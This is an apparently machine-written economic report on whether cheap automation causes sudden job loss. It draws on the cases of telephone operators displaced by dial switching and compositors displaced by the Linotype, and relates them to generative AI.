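# What past cases of sudden task substitution predict about job loss from AI

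## What would it mean for cheap, inferior automation to collapse demand for human work?

Task substitution happens when a machine or a cheaper product takes over work that people used to do for pay. This is an old process and often a slow one. A trade can shrink for decades as older members retire and fewer young people join. Sometimes the change has been much faster. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, has renewed interest in these fast cases because it does many office and creative tasks in seconds and for a small fraction of a worker's wage.

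The strongest form of the claim tested here is that once a substitute is cheap and fast enough, buyers accept worse work, and demand for the human version collapses within a few years. Poor quality would lower the price but not prevent the sale, so the common reassurance that a good professional still does the work better would hardly matter. *Where AI Provides Value*, from Schneier on Security, has a milder version of the premise, that an AI system need only be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable".

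This strong form of the claim would be false if even one well-documented substitute was cheap, fast and worse than human work, but still took thirty years to displace many people. Such a case would be consistent with the weaker claim that cheapness and speed make a fast collapse more likely.

### Terms

A task is one piece of work, such as washing a load of plates. An occupation is the bundle of tasks an employer hires a person to do. A café's kitchen porter, for example, washes plates, mops the floor and takes in deliveries. Displacement is the loss of work, or of pay for an acquired skill, because a machine or a cheaper product now does the task, as when the café buys a dishwasher and cuts the porter's evening shift. If the dishwasher could do the work of two porters at the café's current level of trade, the potential displacement is two. If the café gets busier and lets only one porter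 go, the actual displacement is one. Incumbents are the porters already working there when the machine arrives, and later entrants are people who would have taken the job afterwards, such as a teenager who would have started next summer.

The price gap is the difference between what a buyer pays for human work and for the substitute. For the café, it is the porter's wage for one load minus the cost of the water and electricity. Turnaround is the time between ordering a piece of work and receiving it, such as how long the cook waits for a clean pan. The quality threshold is the lowest quality a given buyer will accept for a given use. A wine bar would reject the watermarked tumblers that the café accepts. Checking cost is what it costs to review and correct the substitute's output until it is acceptable, such as a waiter's pay for the time spent holding glasses to the light and rewashing the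 smeared ones.

Elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If a café cuts the price of coffee by 10 percent and sells 20 percent more cups, the elasticity is 2. For clean plates it is close to zero, because cheaper dishwashing barely changes how many meals people order. High elasticity can save jobs, since a lower price may raise sales so much that the work still done by people grows.

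### Cheap, inferior, collapse, quickly

Each of these four words can fail to describe a case independently of the others, and a case that doesn't fit one of them may provide no evidence about the other three.

Automation should count as cheap only if it still costs less than human work after checking and correction. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that gives each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost, including the risk of errors, legal trouble and lost reputation. An AI system with a much lower direct cost can therefore still be the more expensive choice. Suppose a report costs $100 from a person and $1 from a machine, a reviewer costs $15 per report, and a person has to redo four in ten machine reports. The average report then costs $56. If the reviewer costs $60, it costs $101, which is more than having a person write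 it from the start. So a slow decline in demand for human work is weak evidence against the claim if the substitute only looked cheap. A fast collapse where the full saving was small would count more against it, because something other than price must have caused the collapse, perhaps speed or an employer's wish to escape a strike.

Whether automated work is too inferior to use depends on what the buyer needs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers grade more than 60,000 answers that 41 language models gave to text-based tasks from the workers' own line of work. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers were usable as delivered, 49.7 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The sample excludes tasks where a language model would save little time and ends in the third quarter of 2025, so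 these figures don't represent all work or current models. Still, a buyer who wants only the minimum could use more than twice as many of the answers as one who wants above-average work. Neither buyer knows beforehand which answers are good enough, so checking them adds a cost. According to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), the pressure on human work is strongest where output is standardized, review is cheap and buyers tolerate "good enough", and weaker where errors are costly or regulation requires human responsibility.

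If the substitute is better on the things buyers care about, human workers lost on quality, and the case doesn't show whether buyers will accept something worse. This could well happen with AI. In the market experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), games made entirely by AI outperformed those made by both amateurs and professionals, and labeling a game as human-made did not raise what consumers would pay for it.

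Demand for human work could fall by a fifth and then level off, which would be a decline but not a collapse. The substitute might also sell mostly to people who never bought the human version. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) gives the example of personal photocopiers, which in the late 1970s reached school librarians and bowling-league operators who had been making do with carbon paper. Booming sales of a cheap product are therefore poor evidence of displacement, which is better measured by how much human work remains.

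A long period in which people and the cheap substitute sell side by side would count against "quickly". Speed also matters in itself. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models a retraining system that can take only so many people at once. When adoption outruns that capacity, workers who would have retrained without a queue leave the labor force instead, and many stay out. Under the paper's accounting, the faster of two adoption paths breaks even in market output only if it leaves labor productivity 12.0 percent higher at full adoption (7.2 percent for welfare). However, if retraining places are scarce enough, many workers drop out under the slower path too, so the faster path adds less harm.

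### Sudden for one office, slow for a country

Suppose a company with a hundred offices automates five a year, installing each office's machine overnight. Every displaced worker loses the job in a day, but half the company's work is still there after ten years. If its rivals start later, the national figures fall even more slowly, so an economist using census data sees a gradual decline where the workers remember a sudden loss. Both descriptions are right, which is why arguments about whether a past change was "sudden" often remain unresolved.

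Unemployment may also rise slowly and then spike within the same economy. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines can cut workers gradually as AI improves. Once the market has split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small further improvement can eliminate the all-human firms at once.

Mertens and colleagues find that AI success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year on short and long tasks alike. They call this pattern a "rising tide" and infer that individual workers are less likely to be blindsided. That inference seems to hold only if buyers vary widely in the quality they will accept. If most buyers in a market want roughly the same quality, even steady improvement will make AI good enough for nearly all of them in a year or two.

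In this report, displacement is abrupt if a specified market loses at least half of its paid human work within any five-year period, a fall of about 13 percent a year. Anything slower is gradual. The time between a machine's invention and its first cheap, usable version is excluded, because the claim applies only once the substitute is cheap and fast. Hours would be the best measure of work, but records rarely include them, so the number of workers or jobs posted often has to be used instead.

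Defining collapse as the loss of about half of an occupation's work in five years is a convention, but it separates collapse from ordinary retirement. Where careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, retirement removes an eighth of an occupation in five years, so losing half means that people leave early or work fewer hours. But where people usually stay only two or three years, an occupation can halve within five years without anyone being dismissed.

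Whether a case counts as a collapse also depends on the "stated market". Paid human work on cheap logos sold online could halve within a year while employment in graphic design hardly changes. Anyone who picks a narrow enough market can find an abrupt collapse, but it matters much less if the people in that market could move to similar work.

### Four things that can fall

Even within one market, "demand for human work" covers four outcomes that need not change together: how much work people do, the price they get for it, how many people are employed, and what happens to the workers already in the market.

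Suppose ten people each finish 100 pieces of work a month at $20 a piece. If a machine takes half the work, the employer may dismiss five of them or keep all ten on half time, which leaves employment unchanged but halves everyone's income. The ten may instead keep all 1,000 pieces by cutting their price to $10, and then neither a head count nor a count of pieces would show the loss. That last outcome is displacement in the sense given above, since the workers have lost pay for a skill they still use, but it does not meet the yardstick for abruptness, so prices need to be tracked separately. *Human-Provenance Verification* raises the same concern about AI, which makes the remaining workers less scarce even if it does not reduce their number, and their pay depends on scarcity.

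Workers already in an occupation can fare better or worse than its total employment suggests. If employers shrink the occupation by not replacing people who leave, current workers may suffer little harm. The loss falls instead on people who would have been hired later, and they don't appear in any record of layoffs. Current workers do worst when the change surprises them, because people who think they are safe have little reason to retrain in advance. The producers in *Creative destruction* expected their games to outsell the AI's and changed their minds only after seeing the AI at work.

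### Where the idea comes from

The business version goes back to Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces it to his study of disk-drive makers, published in full in 1997. Established firms kept improving their drives for their most demanding customers, beyond what ordinary customers could use. Newcomers could then enter at the bottom of the market with products that were worse by the usual measures but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. They improved their products, moved up the market, and took over the main part of it. This is called low-end disruption, and the other standard examples are steel minimills and discount stores.

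Most customers will not switch to a new product merely because it costs less, according to the 2015 article by Christensen and colleagues. They wait until its quality satisfies them and then enjoy the lower price. This is close to the opposite of the view people often cite Christensen for, that cheap and worse beats expensive and good. Complete substitution "may take decades", if it comes at all. Department stores were still trading more than fifty years after the first discount store opened. The pace depends largely on how fast the cheap product improves. According to the 2018 review by Christensen and colleagues, newcomers displaced disk-drive firms every few years, but displacement took several decades in steel and discount retail, and cheap hotels hardly ever threatened luxury ones.

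Researchers dispute how well the theory fits its own examples. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's cases, and argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* that many did not meet the theory's conditions. Another study listed in the 2018 review, by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, found that potentially disruptive technologies rarely disrupt firms, though they are more likely to when they are cheaper. All of this work tracks what happens to firms, which is a poor guide to what happens to jobs, because workers at a failed company can move to the competitor that beat it, and a company can survive by dismissing staff.

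*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects of automation on demand for human work. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines take tasks from people. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production increases output and spending, and with them the need for people in the remaining tasks. A third effect, reinstatement, raises demand through new tasks in which people have the advantage. The paper attributes the slower growth of employment over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

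The term "so-so" automation describes a machine just good enough to replace a worker and hardly better. Supermarket self-checkout is the usual example. If a task costs $10 by hand and $9.50 by machine, automating it takes $10 of work from a worker and saves the buyer 50 cents. If the machine does it for $1, the worker loses the same $10, but the buyer has $9 to spend elsewhere, some of it on other people's labor.

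Low price and poor quality, the two features of "cheap, inferior automation", have opposite effects on the economy. A very large price gap should soften the loss across the economy, though not for the worker who is replaced. The worst combination is a substitute that looks very cheap and takes over the work, but whose savings are then used up by the cost of checking and poor results.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when an AI worker cost 0.7 of a human wage, and by 9.2 points when it cost the full wage. The rise was smaller with cheaper AI because firms expanded and some of the new positions went to people. At equal cost, AI still displaced people, but only because it applied for jobs several times faster. The simulated market is small and the result depends on firms growing when their costs fall, but it is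 a reason to consider price and speed separately in real cases. The most useful of these are telephone operators, typesetters, glass blowers, translators, stock photographers and online freelancers.

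## How quickly did automatic switching replace telephone operators, and who lost by it?

Telephone operation is one of the best-documented cases of automation. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, replaced operators one city at a time, local newspapers printed the dates, and the census counted operators as a separate occupation. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used these records for two studies, one of why AT&T took so long to automate and one of what happened to the women whose work disappeared.

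### The operator's work

Every subscriber's line ran into a switchboard at the local telephone exchange, where operators connected calls by plugging wires into sockets. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how most local calls in a city needed at least two operators. When a light came on, an "A" operator asked the caller for the number and passed the request to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Other operators built long-distance connections, looked up numbers or dealt with faults on the line.

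In 1920 about nine in ten operators were white, American-born women, and most of those were under 26. AT&T looked for women with pleasing voices, good eyesight and quick arithmetic, and it did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than most alternatives open to these women, but turnover reached 40 percent a year. Many women therefore held the job at some point, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates the share at 13.7 percent among white, American-born women born around 1900.

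Operators' work became more complicated as AT&T's network grew. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 499,500 for 1,000 subscribers, 1,999,000 for 2,000, and more than a billion for 45,000. Operators had to be able to make any of these connections. In a large city this meant reaching more sockets, learning more exchange names and passing more calls through a second or third operator, so each new subscriber cost more to serve than the last.

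The national figures show this only faintly, probably because the problem was severe in big cities and hardly existed in small towns. Between 1917 and 1922 the number of telephones rose by 22 percent, the number of calls by 13 percent, and the industry's female workforce by 21 percent, so the number of women rose per call but not per telephone. Over the previous fifteen years, total employment per million calls had fallen. Still, AT&T's managers were worried, and an internal memo of 1930 warned that at the current rate of growth the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

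Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. In the later version with a rotary dial, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the two lines were connected. The switch replaced the operator's plugging of cords, but callers now had to find the right number and dial it without mistakes. AT&T's companies taught people to do this with demonstrations, radio announcements and short films, and some customers were annoyed at having to do it. Supermarket self-checkout similarly divides a cashier's work between machine and customer.

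### Was dial service cheaper, or worse?

AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found no real savings and no improvement in service. About a decade later, the equipment could match operators on connection times and errors. In 1917 the company's engineers began to recommend it for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent. They recommended keeping the operators in small cities with a single exchange, where the same equipment was still expensive.

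Subscribers saw none of the saving from automatic switching. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, telephone rates typically went up when a city changed to dial. Regulators allowed AT&T a certain return on its capital, so new equipment gave it a reason to ask for higher rates. AT&T, as the employer, faced the difference in price between operators and machines, but its customers could not pay less for a dial line or pay extra to keep an operator. The case is therefore a poor test of how much quality buyers will give up for a lower price.

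For an ordinary local call, dial and operator service were about equally good. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation*, cite an AT&T estimate that dialing saved 2.4 seconds a call, or less than an hour and a half a year for a business telephone. Callers lost a person who could help when they did not know how to reach someone, though operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

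While AT&T was holding back, some independent telephone companies installed Strowger's automatic system, especially in small rural exchanges that were hard to staff day and night. Without it, these exchanges might have had no service overnight. Like the sales of Christensen's personal photocopiers, these installations probably displaced few people.

### Thirty years to start and sixty to finish

AT&T made its first conversion to its own dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after Strowger's invention. Dial service reached 32 percent of the telephones in the Bell System (AT&T and its regional companies) by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. AT&T made its last conversion on June 4, 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, a community of about 2,000 people off the California coast.

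Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the slow start mostly to everything around the switchboard that had to change. Connecting a call was a narrow task, but AT&T had built its whole business on the assumption that a person would do it. Subscribers in large cities had numbers made up of an exchange name and four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but could not enter on a dial with ten holes. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange name. It also needed new telephones, new directories, another way to time and bill calls, and equipment that could pass calls between dial and manual exchanges. Some exchanges needed new buildings. AT&T's costs shifted from wages that varied with the number of calls to a large fixed investment, and regulators had to approve the new rates. Even after AT&T had a routine for all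 this, a city took two or three years to prepare for a cutover that lasted a few minutes.

Feigenbaum and Gross also give a small mathematical model of the problem. A firm carries out several activities, each of which combines a task of its own with one shared task, in this case switching. Automating either task lowers the cost of the activity by α/2. The cost is also lower by β if both tasks use the same technology, whether that is manual or automatic. If doing everything by hand without this bonus costs 1, the cost per activity is

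- 1 − β with no automation,
- 1 − α/2 if the firm automates only the shared task,
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. The manual system then costs 0.85. Automating only the switchboard raises the cost to 0.90, because the new switch doesn't fit the old billing, numbering and equipment. Automating everything lowers the cost to 0.65, but the firm must pay a fixed sum for each task it converts. If the market is too small to justify that expense, it makes sense for the firm to change nothing, even though the machine switches calls more cheaply than an operator.

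Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model shows only that this could have happened. The census provides some indirect evidence that it did. After a cutover, local telephone companies employed about 10 percent more female clerks, 14 percent more electrical engineers, and fewer electricians, which suggests that they reorganized and did not just cut operators. But the equipment was also not good enough until about 1917, and it is hard to say how much of the thirty-year delay each obstacle caused. Most of those years fall outside the test anyway, because the switch was not yet both cheap and usable.

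The sixty years after 1919 are more relevant, and city size explains much of the timing of conversion in that period. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service. The share was 79 percent for the next fifty, 31 percent for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. AT&T did not convert cities sooner where a larger share of young women already had jobs, which is some evidence against a general labor shortage as the cause. The Depression and wartime limits on copper interrupted the program, but neither lasted long enough to explain why it took sixty years.

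AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it automate faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, partly because rivals would have split the market, leaving each firm fewer calls over which to spread the cost. The answer is uncertain, but American regulation was clearly not the only possible source of delay. In Britain, where a state postal service ran the telephones, the first automatic exchange opened in 1912 and the last manual one closed in 1976. In Australia, where a state postal service also ran them, the change took from 1912 to 1991.

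The result was a slow change in national employment, as the census counts in Feigenbaum and Gross show:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Of these, white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 | 52,000 | 92,000 | 108,000 | 42,000 |
| Operators of private switchboards in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

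Nationally, the displacement of operators was clearly gradual. During the first decade of conversions, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose by 35 percent, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could automate it. In the 1930s the number fell by only 16 percent, or about 5 percent if operators at the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and large firms are included.

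For young women the decline was much steeper, about 61 percent in ten years, while the number of all other operators in the industry grew by almost half. That is still slower than a halving every five years, although a census taken every ten years could miss a faster drop within the decade. The Depression must also have played a part, since the country had fewer telephones in 1932 than in 1927.

### What a cutover did to the job

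Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city converted to dial so they could separate its effect from other changes. They took dates from an AT&T list and a search of more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then matched them to the complete censuses of 1910 to 1940. Their data cover nearly 3,000 cities, 332 of which had begun switching to dial by 1940. Their main estimates use only cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted. Cities of that size usually switched all their subscribers at once, while larger ones switched one exchange at a time.

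They then use an event study, which lines cities up by years since cutover instead of by calendar year. They measure how an outcome changed in a city after its cutover and subtract the change over the same years in cities that did not convert, allowing for differences in city size. For example, if the share of young working women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points in a converted city and rose by 0.3 points in similar unconverted ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.8 points.

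This comparison is reliable only if the two groups of cities would otherwise have changed in similar ways. The timing of conversions makes that fairly believable, because the managers of AT&T's regional companies often treated similar places differently. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. Young women's employment rates had also followed similar paths in the two groups before the conversions.

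The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a cutover to automatic switching and did not recover. The census was taken only once a decade, so it cannot track a single city month by month, but cities counted within two years of their cutover already show the drop. These operator jobs had made up nearly 2 percent of all employment for young, white, American-born women in the affected cities.

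Older operators did better than young ones because the remaining work, such as long-distance calls, needed experience, and the average age at the switchboard rose. In their study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate the effect on female operators of all ages at −0.443 on a logarithmic scale. They describe this as a reduction of nearly 50 percent, but it converts to about 36 percent. For young women, a cutover was abrupt displacement by this report's definition. For operators as a whole, the reduction probably fell somewhat short of that definition and well short of the 70 to 80 percent that AT&T's engineers had thought possible in large cities.

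The change was abrupt because of how a telephone exchange works. In a small city, AT&T made one decision for every subscriber, and technicians then cut the wires to the old switchboard. In most markets, by contrast, buyers adopt a cheap substitute one at a time, as each decides it is good enough. A much smaller price gap would have produced an equally sudden change, as long as it was large enough for AT&T to go ahead. The price gap seems to have determined when a city converted more than how fast its operators lost their work.

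### The women already at the switchboard

High turnover let AT&T shrink its workforce without dismissing everyone. With turnover of 40 percent a year, a company that stops hiring loses half its staff in about sixteen months, and AT&T knew about each cutover two or three years ahead. It also hired temporary operators for the final months. But some women had hoped to make a career of the job, and Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow individuals from one census to the next to find out what became of them.

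Tracing operators from one census to the next is difficult because most women changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach old records to their ancestors' pages. If a descendant had attached a woman's entries from both censuses, the researchers could link them. This gave them 27,473 operators, about 17 percent of those they looked for. Women with descendants who enjoy genealogy may differ from other women, so the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble operators in general. They also checked that women in converted cities were no more or less likely to appear in the sample.

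Researchers compared each operator with usually four or five working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhood. They then compared the difference between operators and their neighbors in cities that converted to automatic switching with the same difference in cities that did not. This removes the effect of a bad decade in a particular city, which would have hurt the neighbors too.

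Feigenbaum and Gross found that a cutover made an operator about 8 percentage points less likely to hold that job ten years later. The effect looks small next to a fall of 50 to 80 percent because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Without a cutover, they were about 25 points more likely than their neighbors to be operators a decade later, so dial removed about a third of that difference. Among women over 25 at the start, the loss was 12 to 14 points.

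Few displaced operators found other work in the telephone industry. A cutover to automatic switching raised an operator's chance of having a different job in the industry by only 1 percentage point, and hardly changed her chance of running a private switchboard elsewhere. Operators as a group were about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Those over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working, which means that more than half of the older women who lost this work had no job at the next census. The estimates for younger women are smaller and less certain.

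Those who kept working were 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry. They were also 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations paid about 5 percent less than they would have without the cutover. Both pay figures use the typical earnings of women in each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages, so they don't include pay cuts for women who kept the same job title. Older operators were also more likely to have moved away from the city.

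These averages probably understate the harm to women who were still at the switchboard on the last day. The researchers count everyone who was an operator at the start of the decade, but the cutover might come nine years later, when many had already left to marry or take other work. A government survey published in 1933 covered displaced operators specifically, though only 78 of them in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, in places such as shops, offices, factories and restaurants, and 27, about a third, had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

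### The women who came afterwards

A girl who was ten at the cutover lost the chance of getting a switchboard job when she was older. With turnover of 40 percent a year, 100 operator positions would have provided 40 openings a year and as many as 400 over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dial may have closed off this way into working life for 10 to 15 percent of young women in the generations where the job was most common.

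Yet their employment rate did not fall. The estimated change in the share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were working is +0.03 percentage points, and staying in school and marrying were no more common either. But the standard error of the employment estimate is 0.43 points, so the usual 95 percent range runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, and the lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of this population. The best estimate is that other work replaced all the lost jobs, but the data do not quite rule out that it replaced none of them.

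Growth in other occupations makes it more likely that the lost operator jobs were fully replaced. Among young women with jobs, the share working as telephone operators fell by 1.51 percentage points after a cutover. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points, in typing and secretarial work by 0.52, in beauty parlors by 0.12 and in operating office machines by 0.05. These gains add up to 1.50 points, but the estimates are too imprecise to support such a close match, and the shares working as other office clerks and sales clerks also changed, though not by statistically clear amounts. Women in their early twenties went into secretarial work, at similar pay, somewhat more than into restaurants. Teenagers went mostly into restaurants, where pay was lower. Across the whole group, the typical pay of the occupations women held fell by 1 percent, and by about 2 percent for those under 21. Later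 entrants therefore lost something too, but much less than the incumbents.

### Why did employment hold up?

Feigenbaum and Gross's results did not change when they controlled for each city's expected employment growth, based on its mix of industries. This suggests the results don't just reflect AT&T automating cities where jobs were plentiful. The population of young women in these cities also kept growing, so the employment rate probably did not stay up because those without work moved away.

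Young women could have found work by accepting lower pay or by displacing other workers. Wage data from the 1940 census show no clear drop after a cutover, either for young women in general or in the occupations they moved into. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it covers only 72 cutovers and cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. Young women's share of jobs in these occupations did not rise, so they do not seem to have displaced Black women, older women or men.

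Dial service itself does not seem to have created the new jobs. The telephone companies did not hire more young women for other work, and businesses did not hire more of them for private switchboards. Dial service is also unlikely to have caused the productivity effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, because telephone rates rose and the time savings were trivial. Electricity and motor vehicles were spreading in the same decades, but the numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not jump when a city got dial telephones.

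Feigenbaum and Gross prefer the explanation that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer wanted. A doctor who had never been able to compete with AT&T for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. As evidence, they find that most of the growth in secretarial work after cutovers came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In the working-paper version, they also report that help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by roughly 20 percent.

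This account is plausible but incomplete. Advertisements for secretaries and stenographers did not rise, although those jobs are in the group that grew in the census. Restaurants took in more of the young women than offices did, and the researchers found no similar spread of restaurant work into new industries. The general growth of office work probably also helped. About 20 percent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. A shock to 2 percent of young women's jobs is much easier to absorb when the labor market is changing in their favor, but it is not clear that such a market could absorb a shock to 20 percent.

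Feigenbaum and Gross also found that the recovery was weaker in two groups of cities. The first group depended heavily on manufacturing. Factories there employed mostly men, so fewer local employers were likely to want a young woman with clerical skills. The second group had the most severe downturns in the first years of the Great Depression. In those cities, young women's employment did fall after a cutover, and it fell more where the downturn was worse. These comparisons divide 261 converted cities into smaller groups, so they are less certain than the main result, but the steady relationship with the severity of the Depression is unlikely to be due to chance.

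## Why did typesetting jobs recover after the Linotype?

AT&T's switchboard jobs never came back after a cutover, and young women went into other kinds of work. Typesetting jobs did recover. Newspapers that bought the Linotype, a machine that cast type a line at a time, cut their staffs sharply in the mid-1890s, but by about 1900 they seem to have employed as many printers as before. The fullest account is *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* by the economist George Barnett (1926). Its chapter on the Linotype was first published in 1904, so it covers the machine's arrival but not the end of the trade, which came much later with computers.

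### From single letters to a whole line

Compositors, the printers who assembled type, picked metal letters one at a time from a case with a compartment for each letter and placed them in a hand-held tray. When a line was nearly full, they added extra spaces until it fitted the column exactly. An average compositor set about 700 ems an hour (an em is a unit based on the width of the letter m), which meant reaching into the case some 2,000 times, according to Invention & Technology's *Ready, Go, Set!*. After printing, someone had to put every letter back in its compartment, a job called distribution. *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer, 1929), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated that distribution took about a fifth of the time.

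Inventors had been trying to mechanize typesetting for most of the century. Some of their machines used a keyboard to drop ready-made letters into a line at three times the speed of a fast compositor, but people still had to space the lines and sort the used type for reuse. In London the machines were economical only if women or boys did the sorting for low wages, which the compositors' union would not allow, according to a history of the London trade quoted in History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*.

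The Linotype avoided distribution. Pressing a key released a small mold for one letter. Once the operator had assembled a line of molds, wedges between the words spread them to the width of the column, and the machine pumped molten metal against the row to cast the whole line as a solid bar. The molds returned to their places automatically, and the bars were melted down for reuse after printing. The main inconvenience was that correcting a single comma meant setting the whole line again. Ottmar Mergenthaler's invention had its first public demonstration in July 1886 at the New York Tribune, which then employed nearly a hundred compositors (Wright, 2026, *Twilight of the Velocipede*).

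Machines greatly reduced the hours and labor cost of setting type. According to Kjaer, setting the type for four newspaper pages in 1896 took an average of 350 hours of work in five offices that did it by hand and about 57 hours in five that used machines. The labor cost was $72.16 by hand and $33.64 by machine, not including the cost of the machine. The two groups paid very different hourly rates, so the saving at any one newspaper could have been larger or smaller.

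Barnett found that machine-set type was just as salable as hand-set type, although some newspapers kept hand composition for a time because its spacing was more accurate. So neither the Linotype nor the dial telephone is evidence of whether buyers will accept worse work for a lower price.

### How much work did the machines take over?

Manufacturers in the United States and Canada built only 304 Linotypes in the five years to 1891, when newspapers were mostly trying them out, and then 2,822 in the next four years. By the start of 1904 about 7,500 were in use in the two countries. Barnett estimated the potential displacement from that number in three steps:

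1. An operator set as much type in one hour as a hand compositor did in four, so 7,500 machines could do the work of 30,000 compositors.
2. Many offices ran their machines in two or three shifts. There were about 1.5 operators for every machine, which raises the estimate to 45,000.
3. Operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten. Taking off a fifth leaves 36,000.

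Barnett's figures imply that the United States had roughly 106,000 printers and compositors of all kinds in 1900.

His ratio of four to one is probably cautious, because it assumes that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour. At 700 ems, the ratio is nearly six to one and the estimate rises to about 51,000. But even if the amount of printing had stayed the same, neither figure would equal the number of jobs lost, because the machines also needed about 11,000 operators. If all the operators were former hand compositors, the loss falls from 36,000 places to about 25,000.

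### What happened in the composing rooms

The best figures on actual displacement come from the secretary of the New York printers' union, who reported on fifteen of the city's offices in 1895. Those offices employed 1,512 printers before the machines came and 968 after installing 293 Linotypes. Employment fell by 36 percent, with fewer than two jobs lost per machine.

Counting the machine operators explains most of the difference between this and Barnett's ratio of four to one. Operators averaged only 3,445 ems an hour at this early stage, so the 293 machines did the work of about 1,000 hand compositors. Between 300 and 400 printers ran them. If the amount of type set had not changed, the offices would have needed 600 to 700 fewer printers, but they employed 544 fewer. The difference of 100 or so jobs could reflect extra typesetting, which Barnett thought began almost at once, but the assumptions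 about speed and hours are too rough to confirm this.

Hand composition shrank much faster than the number of printers. At least 840 of the 1,512 printers stopped setting type by hand, because they either lost their jobs or moved to a machine. Few Linotypes existed before 1892, so this displacement from the task was probably abrupt, happening within five years. The 36 percent fall in printers' jobs was not abrupt by the same standard. The true loss may have been worse, because the offices had also used 396 substitutes for regular printers, and the report does not count them after the change.

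Melbourne's newspapers made deeper cuts than New York's. The Age went immediately from 120 compositors to 44, a fall of 63 percent, and its rival the Argus was left with 20, according to the city's Old Treasury Building museum. AustLit's *Print Workers* reports that Australian daily newspapers lost two-thirds of their compositors in the 1890s. These abrupt losses look worse partly because the New York figures include printers whose work the machine did not affect, and partly because Australian publishers were cutting costs during a severe depression.

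People at the time expected the job losses to last. In 1898, the printers' union in Auckland considered a government offer of land for compositors who had lost their work, the Press Association's *The Type-Setting Machine* reported. In September 1899, the Irish socialist James Connolly wrote in *Compositors and the Linotype* that about 140 of Dublin's union compositors were unemployed and that the trade was "practically ruined". He thought the outlook in America was even worse.

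By then American printers were probably already recovering. Their worst years were 1894 to 1896, during a national depression. Barnett judged that from about 1897, growing demand for typesetting more than made up for the labor the machines saved. His evidence is indirect. Complaints about displacement in the union's journal became much rarer after 1896, and printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers that had bought Linotypes in about 1895 employed as many printers in 1900 as they had before the machines. A quarter of a century later, Kjaer also concluded that the number of compositors soon passed its old level, and that it kept rising until after the First World War. Neither had a yearly count of compositors, so the date of the recovery is approximate. AustLit reports that in Australia, too, higher production eventually made up for the lost jobs.

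### More pages, and fewer ready-made ones

Newspaper publishers at first kept most of the savings from the Linotype. Their higher profits led to stronger competition, and they competed partly by printing larger newspapers. Printers of books and commercial jobs competed on price, and in 1896 a trade journal criticized them for giving the savings away to the public. Editors also became more willing to throw out finished typesetting when later news arrived.

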